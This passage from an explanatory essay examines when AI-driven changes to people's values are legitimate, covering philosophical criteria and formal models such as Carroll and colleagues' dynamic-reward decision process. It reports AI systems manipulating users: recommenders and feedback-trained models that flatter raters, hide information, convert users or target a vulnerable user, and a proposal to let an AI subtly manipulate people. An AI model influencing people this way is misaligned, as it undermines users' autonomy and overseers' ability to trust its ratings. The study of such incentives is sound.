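One reader of Ammann's essays replied that a person's fundamental values are the ones she would never want to lose, so anything she is happy to revise must be only a means to them. Ammann considers a similar objection. If I want a yellow box because I think it contains chocolates, I will lose interest when I find it empty, but I will like chocolate as much as before. Some moral changes probably work this way. A student who gives up chicken after learning about factory farms may have cared about suffering all along. But the reader granted that people don't clearly distinguish their fundamental values from the rest, so an AI system could hardly be sure which ones to protect.

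Another reader tried several simple rules and found a problem with each. If a change is illegitimate because it rearranges someone's brain chemistry, the rule excludes antidepressants as well as heroin. If a change is acceptable because the person took the drug voluntarily, the rule allows schizophrenia unexpectedly caused by an antidepressant. And if the person has to approve of the predictable effects beforehand, she might still agree to take a pill that makes her 1% more like a mass murderer in exchange for $1 million.

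Suppose someone takes a pill that makes her mind murder slightly less. A second pill then looks more attractive than the first did. By the fiftieth, she may have approved of every step both before and after taking it, yet become someone who would have horrified her at the start. A system that asked its user to endorse changes one at a time could therefore miss that the user would originally have rejected the combined change.

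She could sign a contract that stops her future self from taking more pills. But her future self may object to the contract, and she would have knowingly created that conflict. Ammann's criterion protects a person's control over her own values, but it does not settle whose control counts when her earlier and later selves disagree.

A third reader described a change that someone endorses now, and would still endorse if she knew much more, but can't correct once it has begun, like crossing a hanging bridge on which stopping halfway would be dangerous. The reader thought such a change could be acceptable without being legitimate. Ammann saw the appeal of this, but doubted that there is a single answer to what someone would endorse if she knew more, or that anyone could find it out. Ammann also admitted that the criterion would forbid even pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful,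 unless people could back out.

One way to count the bridge crossing as legitimate is to treat a decision at the start as control over the whole process. The traveller knew she wouldn't be able to stop, and chose to cross anyway. But then a woman who knowingly signed away her right to leave a cult would also have controlled what followed. Most people would want to treat these cases differently, perhaps because the bridge takes five minutes and leaves the traveller free on the other side.

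### Aspiring to a new value

Daniel's change is an example of what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration, or working to care about something one doesn't yet fully value or understand. *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas, 2019) describes her example of two students in a music class. Brad only wants a good grade and would be happy to get it without learning to appreciate music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would reject any shortcut that didn't help her appreciate music. She can't yet explain why music is so good, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony.

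Callard argues that Jane acts on a "proleptic" reason. Part of it appeals to the person Jane is now, who wants a good grade, and part reflects the person she is trying to become, who loves music. This partly answers Paul's puzzle about experiences that nobody can imagine beforehand. According to Thomason's review, *Aspiration*, people who decide to become parents imagine parenthood, try to learn about it and spend time with children, so the decision is one moment in a longer change.

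Katsafanas doubts that Jane needs a special kind of reason. He once hated running but wanted to enjoy it. He kept going for the fresh air and the challenge, and came to love running for its own sake as it got easier. Ordinary reasons can explain every stage of that change. Even if he is right, aspiration could still be a sign of legitimacy, because Jane is trying to acquire the value herself.

Aspiration would be a poor test on its own, however. Nobody aspires to a view she has never thought of, so the test would exclude someone who hears a good argument by chance and changes her mind. It would also allow some ugly changes. Katsafanas notes that Callard's aspirants all have people to learn from, but so does a lonely young man who admires men online who despise women and makes himself watch their videos until he feels the same way.

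### Approval and reasons

Asking people beforehand respects those who will have to go through the change and lets them attach conditions to their answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale quote someone who wanted AI never to sound human "unless otherwise asked". But Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* (2021) observes that some people who were fairly indifferent to having a child become completely devoted to the child. Their earlier indifference is a poor reason to think anything is wrong with their devotion.

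Asking people afterwards whether they approve of a change has the opposite problem, because the change may have produced the approval. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), some philosophers reply that a person's approval counts only if it has an acceptable history. This seems right, but it means we have to examine that history before we can rely on the approval.

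Another test is whether the person could respond to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes two versions. In the first, a person governs herself only if she can recognise and act on the reasons that actually exist. In the second, she must be able to evaluate her motives in light of her other beliefs and desires, and adjust those motives. A woman who grew up with false information but still questions her views may fail the first version and pass the second. A pupil whose teachers have left him unable to question his own attitudes fails both.

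The second version suits an AI system better because the system needn't decide what is truly valuable, although it still needs some idea of what good reasoning is. Heng (2024), in *Moral change*, suggests that people may consult the values most central to their lives before they endorse a new moral view. Heng thinks existing explanations of moral change miss this step. If so, an influence that gave someone no chance to consult those values would be suspect even if everything she heard was true.

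### Honesty and a way back

Honesty is easier to check than self-determination, but it isn't enough to make a change legitimate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines rational persuasion as influence that has transparent goals and lets a person reflect, so that she changes her mind only if she still finds the evidence convincing. It defines manipulation as deliberately subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy. Deception, or deliberately causing false beliefs, is one form of manipulation. Alice's assistant could have soothed her using only true statements. It might not even count as a manipulator under this definition, because it learned this behavior in training and perhaps nobody meant to subvert anything.

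*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support human agency, is stricter about some honest influence. It deducts five points from an assistant that directly pressures a user to abandon a stated value, and three from one that uses subtle tactics, including counterarguments she didn't ask for, to steer her away from it. A good philosophy teacher would regularly lose points under this rule. It makes sense for an assistant helping a user write a letter, but less sense for one helping her examine her beliefs.

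Sharma and colleagues ask instead whether a person's judgment is authentic to her values. They don't object to deference as such, since children defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to defer. In their example, someone knows that a forest matters, but an AI unconsciously pressures her into thinking that economic needs should come first. They would object equally if it had pushed her the other way. But applying this test requires knowing which values were hers to begin with, which is hard if they were already changing.

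Reversibility is attractive because it limits the damage from mistakes. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more power an AI system has over people's preferences, the stronger the requirements should be for endorsement, disclosure, reversibility and the chance to contest its influence. Kanwal and Tran similarly want a system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants.

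But a change can be easy to reverse and still be wrong. The reader who proposed the murder pill also thought that cults are very bad at keeping members. If so, Elsa may well leave and lose interest in jazz, but the cult will still have wronged her by drugging her. Some good changes are also hard to undo. For example, someone who has learned how factory farms treat chickens can't simply choose to forget it.

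### Does it matter whether the new value is right?

On a substantive view, the legitimacy of a change depends on whether the new value is right. If a harmless trick cured a man of racism, many people would find it hard to object. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparing people with how they would have developed without the AI is inadequate when their existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence. A defender of this view can also answer Ammann's worry about changing standards by arguing that if some values really are better than others, we can judge a change by the better ones, whatever the person thinks before or after.

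The substantive view requires someone to decide which values are better. Heng discusses the liberal fear that intellectuals who impose moral views on the public will erode people's freedom. This fear seems even more reasonable when a company's assistant talks to millions of people. The substantive view also can't explain what was wrong with Elsa's change, since there is nothing wrong with loving jazz.

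Nazi schooling was much worse than harmless lessons taught by the same methods would have been, because what it taught also endangered other people. We can therefore care a great deal about what someone comes to value without thinking that a good result justifies every method.

### Wanting only what one can get

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, one that people form to fit what is available to them. Elster, in *Sour Grapes*, describes the fox's change as happening behind his back, which distinguishes it from deliberately training oneself to want less.

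Adaptive preferences are a problem for any theory based on satisfying people's desires. If people adapted completely to whatever happened, anything we did would satisfy them, so we couldn't use their preferences to decide what to do.

Suppose a medical school refuses to admit women. A woman who rates a career in medicine at 9 out of 10 and one in nursing at 6 becomes a nurse. Five years later, she rates medicine at 4 and nursing at 8. A system that measured her satisfaction would record a rise from 6 to 8, and that rise would give it no reason to help her challenge the school. Nobody lied to her or argued with her, and she may sincerely approve of her new ranking, so a test that checks only for a manipulator would not flag the change as illegitimate.

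*In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal distinguishes them from the irrational ones. A footballer who loses the use of his legs and comes to love chess may think about the change carefully and be glad of it. But the nurse's appraisal may have adapted along with her preference. If the school started admitting women, telling her would help to test this. If her old ambition returned, that would suggest that she had given it up only because it was out of reach. If it didn't, she might prefer nursing, or she might feel that it was too late to start again.

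### Five cases

The table applies the criteria to five of the influences researchers have studied. The curriculum is the Chinese politics course, and the directive chatbot is one instructed to argue for a moral position. "Unknown" means the evidence can't settle the matter, and "disputed" means people could agree on all the facts and still disagree.

| Criterion | Meat-ethics class | Canvassing conversation | School curriculum | Secretly reversed survey | Directive chatbot |
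| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person directed the change | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| She aspired to the new value | Unknown | Unlikely | Unlikely | No | Unlikely |
| She approved beforehand | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| She approved afterwards | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| She responded to reasons | Unknown | Disputed | Unknown | No | Unknown |
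| Nobody deceived her | Probably | Probably | Unknown | No | Not if it hid its aim |
| She could go back | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Probably |
| The new value is right | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Depends on direction | Depends on direction |

Every entry in the two rows on approval is "Unknown" because the researchers don't report asking about it. Future experiments could add questions about approval fairly easily.

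The secretly reversed survey is the clearest case. It changed people's views by giving them a false record of their own opinions, so it fails on self-determination, reasons and honesty. The trick could turn a supporter of mass surveillance into an opponent or the reverse, and on the substantive view, strangely, it was acceptable for anyone who ended up with the correct position. On that view, the influence of the two chatbots that argued for opposite moral theories also depends on which theory is correct, even though they used similar means.

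The meat-ethics class and the Chinese curriculum both gave one-sided material to students who hadn't chosen it. But a student in California could tell her teacher that the article was wrong and still buy a burger, while a Chinese pupil risked more by arguing with a government-approved textbook. If the textbooks were accurate about local elections, the curriculum would be more legitimate for its honesty, but still less legitimate because it limited students' self-determination.

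People who agree about what happened in a canvassing conversation can still disagree about whether it changed voters legitimately. Someone who thinks that only arguments are reasons may say that the personal stories that made the conversations about immigrants effective bypassed voters' judgment. Someone else may say that a story about an immigrant's life gave voters information they had lacked. Researchers could learn more by telling voters afterwards how typical the story was and checking whether an unusual one lost its effect.

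Whether the directive chatbot changes people's views legitimately depends largely on whether they know its instructions. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, showing people a campaign chatbot's instructions roughly halved its effect. The part that disappeared seems to have depended on people not knowing what the chatbot was doing, which is a good reason to call it illegitimate. The rest remained after disclosure, but it could still have come from false claims or the sheer volume of argument.

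## What goes wrong when a learner optimises the preferences of one moment?

Most criteria for a legitimate change concern how the change came about, such as whether the person directed it and whether anyone deceived her. AI developers usually train a system on a simpler score for how much people like what it does, even though the system may change what they like. Carroll and colleagues, who devised the example of Alice and her diet, built a mathematical model of this problem.

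### A decision process in which the person can change

They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that makes a series of choices. It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. A reward function R gives every step a number. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total over its horizon of H steps:

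total reward = sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over steps t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

Here sₜ is the state at step t and aₜ is the action the agent takes. R never changes, which is fine for a game with fixed rules but not for a person whose preferences change.

Carroll and colleagues therefore add a human state, θ, which covers anything in the person that affects how she judges what the AI does, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition function now gives the probability of the next situation and the next θ together, so the AI's actions can alter both. They call this a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. The total becomes:

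total reward = sum of R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over steps t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

This formula doesn't specify which θ should judge each step. Alice may give a late-night burger one score as she orders it and another the next morning. Making θ part of the situation, so that a single reward function covers everything, doesn't help, because someone would still have to decide how that function scores the burger.

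Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available method would infer about her at a given moment, so it can reflect hunger and temptation as well as settled values. If Maria says 4 one day and 6 another while her baseline stays at 5, the model may treat the difference as a change in her reward function.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it does nothing, he stays in his natural state or returns to it. In his natural state, he scores being shown a conspiracy theory at −100 and would want the system never to do it, even if he became a believer. As a believer, he scores it at +100 and would want the system to keep going even if he stopped believing.

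To keep the sums simple, suppose that both versions of Bob score doing nothing at 0. If Bob judges each step as he is at that step, three steps give:

influence every time: −100 + 100 + 100 = 100

do nothing: 0 + 0 + 0 = 0

So the highest-scoring policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he would have objected at the start. If he had scored doing nothing at 10, influencing him would still score higher, at 100 against 30. Over H steps, influencing him scores −100 + 100 × (H − 1), so the longer the system plans ahead, the more it gains by converting him.

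Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy makes the person's states develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing (the inaction baseline). The definition doesn't require intent, so it includes side effects, and it covers good influence as well as bad.

Allowing more extreme scores may not fix this way of scoring. If Bob really hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could score the first step far below −100, low enough to outweigh all the later gains, but the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could go on like this forever. Adding their scores together also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both.

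Another example shows how much depends on that assumption. A person scores being left alone by the system at 5 and interference at 0. Interference puts him in a state where he scores everything 20 points higher, so being left alone scores 25 and interference 20. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, but interfering twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. If the points measured happiness, some people would say he was better off, but the system would be interfering with someone who prefers to be left alone in both states.

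Letting the initial Bob judge every step works if he starts in his natural state, because three steps of influence then score −300 and the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, three steps of influence score +300, so the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he stops believing them, the system will convert him back, because his new objections don't count. This freezing of a person's preferences at one moment is called lock-in. Learning his preferences again every few months may not help, since if the system has kept Bob a believer, he will just repeat that he likes conspiracy theories.

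Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which both errors can occur. A woman and a robot make soup together, and she comes to enjoy whichever job she does. At first, she enjoys only delivering finished dishes. Each dish needs three onions, so she would have more to enjoy if she liked handling onions. If the robot judges each step by her preferences at that time, it has a reason to block her way to the plates until she gives up on delivering dishes and comes to like handling onions. If it judges every step by her initial preferences, it has a reason to keep her away from the onions, because she might come to like them.

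### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ mainly in who judges each step. The third column assumes that Bob starts in his natural state and that the system plans three steps.

| Objective | What it rewards | What happens to Bob | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | Pleasing the person as she is at each step | He becomes a conspiracy theorist | It pays to make people easier to please |
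| Final | Pleasing the person as she is at the end, who judges every step | He becomes a conspiracy theorist | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | Pleasing the person as she was at the start, who judges every step | The system leaves him alone | It can lock people in or make their later selves miserable |
| Natural-shift | Pleasing the person she would have been at each step had the system done nothing | The system leaves him alone | It ignores the person she actually becomes |
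| Constrained | Pleasing her at each step without altering how she would have developed | The system leaves him alone | It rules out welcome influence and often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | Pleasing her at the current step, with no thought for later ones | The system leaves him alone | It can still influence people, and it plans badly |
| Privileged | Pleasing one chosen version of her, who judges every step | It depends on the version | Someone has to choose the version |
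| Unambiguous improvement | Doing at least as well as inaction in the eyes of every version she could become | The system leaves him alone | Often only inaction passes |

Five of the eight are certain to leave Bob alone, but some of these do badly in other cases. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he will hate it and score each step at −10. The initial objective, which looks only at his initial preferences, still favours pushing him into poetry and keeping him there. Such an objective can therefore give a system a reason to change someone's preferences.

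The natural-shift objective favours the same policy, because without the assistant he would have stayed ambitious. It also does badly with clickbait. Users enjoy a misleading headline when they see it, then become disillusioned and enjoy everything on the site less. If the site had shown them ordinary news, they would have stayed trusting. The natural-shift objective scores each headline by how much these trusting users would enjoy it, so it favours serving clickbait at every step, even after the actual users are sick of it.

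A further problem with using natural development as the standard is that it counts other people's manipulation as natural. Suppose Bob's friends would have turned him into a conspiracy theorist within a year even without the system. The natural-shift objective would then favour showing him conspiracy theories from next year on, and the constrained objective would forbid the system from talking him out of them.

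### Improvement that every version accepts

The last objective allows influence as long as no version of the person loses by it. A policy passes if, for every human state θ that the person could reach:

expected total under the policy, judged by θ ≥ expected total under inaction, judged by θ

Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making things worse for another. For example, suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The Taylor who became a cook would have preferred cooking, and the Taylor who became a teacher would have preferred teaching, but every version of Taylor thinks that staying stuck is worst. The criterion therefore allows the system to encourage either career, although the choice will shape the rest of Taylor's life.

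Inaction is often the only policy that passes, partly because a person can veto a policy from any reachable state, including states that only a manipulator would produce. If the system could turn Taylor into someone who wanted to stay stuck, that person's objection would rule out both careers.

Kanwal and Tran criticise the criterion because it would probably recommend inaction in many real situations, and Carroll and colleagues accept this. But Kanwal and Tran are wrong to say that inaction always satisfies the criterion. It always passes the first test, but it fails the second if another policy is better for everyone, as in Taylor's case.

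The criterion can also be too permissive. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than his target. If the system makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, he drinks the two he originally wanted. The criterion favours this, since no version of him thinks inaction would have been better. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess. It is at least doubtful that frightening him is all right just because every version of him accepts the outcome.

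### Training on human feedback

Developers seldom choose one of these objectives explicitly, but Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble some of them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to score well with the second. By the time raters judge an answer, reading it may already have influenced them. For example, an answer that opens with flattery and sounds authoritative may leave them feeling flattered and reassured before they rate it. In this respect, the method resembles the final objective, and it can reward anything that leaves raters approving, including hiding information.

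Carroll and colleagues explain that the comparison has limits. It treats each token, a word or part of a word, as a separate step that may influence the reader, and it assumes that earlier answers don't affect raters. If we treat a whole answer as one step, the same training looks myopic. The model's incentive is also to influence the rater, who may not be the person who later uses the model.

When users supply the ratings, the training objective depends largely on when they give them. If they rate every reply and the developers train the model to maximise the total over a conversation, the objective is close to real-time. If they rate the conversation only at the end, the objective is close to final. If the developers learn a user's preferences once and then train the model on long simulated conversations, the objective is close to initial.

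There is some direct evidence that training on users' approval can go wrong. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes an experiment in which a safety-trained model was trained further to earn a thumbs-up from users. The ratings rose, so developers who looked only at the average would have seen an improvement. But on rare occasions the model behaved badly towards particular users. One was Pedro, whose addiction to methamphetamine was in the AI's memory.

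### Why shorter planning doesn't reliably help

A simple remedy in Bob's case is to limit how far ahead the system plans. If it plans only one step ahead, it counts only the initial loss of 100 and leaves him alone. A short horizon can also prevent influence that takes many steps.

Clickbait has the opposite pattern, because the benefit comes at once and the harm comes later. A system that looks one step ahead serves clickbait to every user who still enjoys it. If it plans further ahead and users judge each step by their preferences at the time, it serves ordinary news until the last step, then switches to clickbait because their later disillusionment no longer matters. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. But a longer horizon could also introduce another kind of influence, by letting a recommender learn how to make its users addicted.

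As the horizon grows, even a single kind of influence can become worthwhile and then stop being worthwhile. In one constructed example, the system commits at the start either to influencing a person or to leaving him alone. Leaving him alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing him gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on.

| Horizon | Total with influence | Total without |
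| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 steps | 4 | 5 |
| 10 steps | 24 | 10 |
| 16 steps | 15 | 16 |

The system influences him if it plans ten steps ahead, but not if it plans five or sixteen. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about the real-time objective for cases with two human states, predictable effects and no way back from the second state. If the long-run average reward after influence is higher than any policy could achieve without it, influence is always the best choice under this objective when the planning horizon is long enough.

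It can also be hard to know how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a recommender always picks the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. It seems to make one choice at a time, but the length of a session depends on everything it shows afterwards. If the developers keep retraining it on the results and its predictions are accurate enough, it will approach the policy a long-range planner would choose.

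Short-term signals may be especially misleading about AI companions. Gausen (2025) reports in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that people in longitudinal studies sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. A developer who treated each new conversation as a sign of approval would mistake this pattern for success.

### Penalising departures from natural change

In an earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed limiting a recommender's influence on users' preferences without forbidding it. They suggested that designers should predict, before release, how the recommender would change those preferences, and penalise changes they have no reason to trust. They considered it fairly safe for preferences to stay the same or to change as they would have naturally.

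Nobody can observe how users would have developed without the recommender, so the researchers approximated it by predicting how preferences would shift if users saw randomly chosen items. The recommender then maximises:

score = engagement judged by current preferences + w₁ × engagement judged by initial preferences + w₂ × engagement judged by natural preferences

The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much the two additional judges matter. If a recommender turns a chess fan into a fan of celebrity gossip, she will enjoy the gossip, but the score will fall because neither her initial self nor the self that the random feed would have produced would enjoy it.

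The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose preferences they could know exactly. They gave all three terms equal weight and trained recommenders to plan ahead, with these average results:

| Who judges the items | Without penalty | With penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users with their current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users with their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Users with their natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

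Without the penalty, the recommender pushed users' preferences into one small region, where their choices were easier to predict and it could engage them more. Judged by their initial preferences, users got almost nothing from what it showed them. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced current engagement by about 30%, more than the "slight expense" the researchers describe. When they trained the recommenders on a model of users learned only from past choices, as a real company would have to, the penalty still worked and engagement fell by about 14%.

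These results show that the penalty can work as intended, but not that the intended result is good for people. The penalised recommender did better on measures it had been trained to improve. The researchers also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that real users' preferences change in more complicated ways.

A random feed is also an odd way to represent life without a recommender, since a woman who deletes the app might talk to her sister or read a book. For many systems, it isn't clear what doing nothing would mean. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison depends on the setting, so an educational AI might be compared with a human tutor. That seems sensible, since a pupil goes to a tutor to change,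 but the designers then have to decide what a good tutor would do.

### The same numbers for Bob and Diana

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any objective of this kind could work in every case. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants the trainer to do the same next time, even if she objects.

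The numbers and transitions are identical to Bob's. An objective that depends only on these must therefore treat the two alike, so it either nudges Diana and converts Bob or leaves both of them alone. Many people would want to help Diana and protect Bob. (Some would leave Diana alone too, out of respect for her wishes while she is tired.)

One could reply that the model is incomplete, and that a full description of Bob and Diana would give them different numbers. Carroll and colleagues agree that this might work in principle, but think it would be very hard to get all the relevant information from people. How the influence works matters a lot. Diana can see what the trainer is doing and can put her phone down, and the nudge doesn't depend on her believing anything false.

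Kanwal and Tran's version of the model includes some of this information. It represents a person's beliefs separately from her preferences, and what the AI does separately from how its designers present it. If Bob still wants the truth but now believes that a secret society controls the weather, a system that tracked both his beliefs and his preferences could recognise that his new enthusiasm is based on a false belief. Tracking them separately wouldn't help if someone had changed his preferences using only true statements.

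The original model leaves out people's preferences about being changed because the reward for a step depends on the person's current state, the situation and the action, but not on who the person becomes as a result. If a video had a 50% chance of converting Bob, he would have to give it the same score whether or not it did. His −100 could mean that he finds conspiracy theories tedious or that he dreads becoming someone who believes them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models could let people score the change from one human state to another, so Bob could say which he meant.

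## How have researchers tried to build meta-preferences into learners?

Several researchers have tried to give a formal role to wishes like Bob's wish not to become a conspiracy theorist. Some use these wishes to adjust how much a person's other preferences count, and others treat them as limits on what an AI system may do to someone.

### Weighing preferences by other preferences

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a way of combining everything a person wants, including what she wants to want, into one utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. Armstrong had already helped to prove that behaviour alone can't reveal someone's preferences, so the proposal starts with her thoughts. She has what Armstrong calls a partial preference when she imagines two situations that differ in one respect and favours one of them, such as being rich rather than poor.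 Each partial preference has a weight that reflects how strongly she feels it.

The system would find these preferences by asking short hypothetical questions, because a long conversation could create the preferences it was meant to discover. It should also treat with caution a wish like "if a long theory convinces me, I want to believe it", since many incompatible theories might convince the person.

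The system then sorts the preferences by level. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a reply to the proposal, explains that it combines them from the top level down, updating its procedure after each level. Suppose Alice's appetite for burgers has a weight of 6 and her concern for her health a weight of 4. She also wishes her appetite had less say, which the system takes as an instruction to halve its weight. But she thinks she is too hard on herself, and the system takes this as an instruction to halve the effect of that wish. Working downwards, it reduces the cut from 50% to 25% and then applies it:

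weight of appetite = 6 × (1 − 0.25) = 4.5

The burger wins by 4.5 to 4. If the system had ignored Alice's view that she is too hard on herself, her appetite would have fallen to 3 and the salad would have won.

Alice's wishes are the same either way, so what she has for dinner depends on the procedure for combining them. The designer has to decide how many levels of preference to consult, how far a meta-preference can reduce a preference's weight, and how to put hunger and health on one scale. People can have preferences about the procedure too, but the system still needs some procedure for combining those preferences.

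Armstrong accepts that the utility function is constructed rather than discovered, and hopes that any sensible procedure would at least avoid disasters. A strong preference that an AI not kill everyone should outweigh any strange result from the rest of the calculation. This is a fair reason to expect many procedures to agree about catastrophes, but it doesn't help with Alice's dinner, where sensible procedures give different answers.

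*Some Comments* raises a greater concern about the higher levels. People often describe how to reason about values in ways that would be disastrous if an AI followed them, so more levels could make the result worse. The reply also questions whether researchers should design so many parts by hand, since image recognition improved when larger models replaced hand-designed features.

The proposal aims to capture what a person wants around a single moment. Armstrong notes that with a short time window, the method may count passing urges as preferences, while a longer one leaves more time for the person's values to drift or for someone to manipulate them. Leaving room for moral growth is harder still. Armstrong treats it as an open problem, and until it is solved, the method could lock in the values the person held at that moment.

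People also tend to reject values that someone else has worked out for them, whatever those values are. Armstrong suggests involving the person in working out the values, but also considers letting the AI subtly manipulate her into accepting the result if that seems safe. Many people would object to such manipulation more than to anything else the system might do, so a method meant to respect their meta-preferences would violate one of them.

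Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple invented agent with contradictory preferences. Working through the example suggested there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. The example illustrated the method but didn't test whether it could capture what a real person wants.

### Welcome and unwelcome shifts

A recommender system has a narrower task than Armstrong's, but Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that it can't distinguish welcome shifts from unwelcome ones without knowing which changes its users want. They criticise the penalty that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed for shifts that a random feed wouldn't have caused. A man who joins a music service hoping to learn to like opera, for example, wants it to change his taste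 more than a random feed would.

Ashton and Franklin classify people's attitudes to their own tastes:

| | She likes something | She dislikes something |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She is glad of this | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| She wishes it were otherwise | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

A person has a guilty pleasure when she enjoys a film but wishes she didn't, and a guilty hatred when she dislikes exercise and dislikes that about herself. As with Frankfurt's two addicts, a record of what someone watches doesn't show how she feels about liking it.

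People also have wishes about their future tastes. Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on mushroom dishes. A recommender that learned only the dislike would never suggest a mushroom recipe, and so might keep that author from losing the dislike. A recommender could also make the opposite mistake and assume that everyone with a guilty pleasure wants to lose it. Ashton and Franklin point out that a person can feel guilty about enjoying something without wanting to stop.

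They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than preferences. Walking past a fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change both. The expectation is plausible, but they support it by citing the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, not repeated measurements of people's meta-preferences.

Their main proposal is that a recommender should predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask for permission before showing it. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about violence before they buy a ticket. The recommender's job would be much harder, because a ratings board only has to describe the film, not predict how it will change each viewer. Asking about one item at a time would also miss slow changes, like those caused by the pills that each make murder seem slightly less bad.

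Another suggestion seems easier to carry out. The system could show a user its guess about her tastes, such as that she likes musicals from the 1970s, and let her confirm or reject it. If she rejects it, the system could treat her recent viewing as an anomaly, perhaps from a week when her mother was staying.

Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender might get around a user's meta-preferences by changing them first. If it persuaded a user that caring about wasted time was snobbish, she might consent to any amount of celebrity gossip. They don't know how easy this would be.

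Their central argument is hard to dispute on whether a change is welcome, because that depends on what the person wants. But a welcome change can still be illegitimate, as when a cult member is grateful for the drugs that made her love jazz. Meta-preferences are therefore necessary for judging changes, but they aren't always enough.

Ashton and Franklin's 2022 paper is a position paper, and they didn't build a recommender or test one with users. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that today's recommenders can't infer second-order preferences from behaviour, so a better one would almost have to ask users what they want recommended, and should also explain why they see what they see. The claim about behaviour is slightly too strong, because a woman who installs an app to block gossip sites has shown fairly clearly what she thinks of her habit, though the sites may record only her clicks.

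After asking users what they want, designers still have to turn the answers into a feed. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults who use social media, observes that researchers know little about how users weigh values against one another. For example, if a user asks for news that is both accurate and uplifting, the system has to decide how high to rank an accurate report of a famine.

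### Constraints on how a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran use meta-preferences to rule out policies. Their system estimates a person's well-being over a whole course of events and looks for the policy that most improves it, but only among policies that satisfy certain constraints.

They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. For example, a medical student may want to stay in bed, aim to pass Friday's exam, think of herself as reliable, and value helping the sick. Together, these layers make up her preference state θₜ at step t, which changes along with everything else:

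(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Here x is the state of the world, b is what she believes about it, a is the AI's action, and m is how the AI presents things, such as the order of options on a screen. The probabilities of the next state of the world and of her next preferences and beliefs depend on these four variables and on her current preferences, θ. The AI can't observe θ or b directly, so it has to infer them from what she does and says.

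The first constraint, inner coherence, limits conflict between the layers. Kanwal and Tran describe someone who works to support a family, but whose job demands so much that it undermines that commitment. The constraint is:

sum of γᵗ × D(θₜ, sₜ) over steps t = 0, 1, …, T ≤ ε

D measures how much the layers disagree about what to do in situation sₜ, which consists of the world and the person's beliefs about it. The discount γ is at most 1, and a lower value makes later conflict count for less. The tolerance ε is the most conflict allowed in total.

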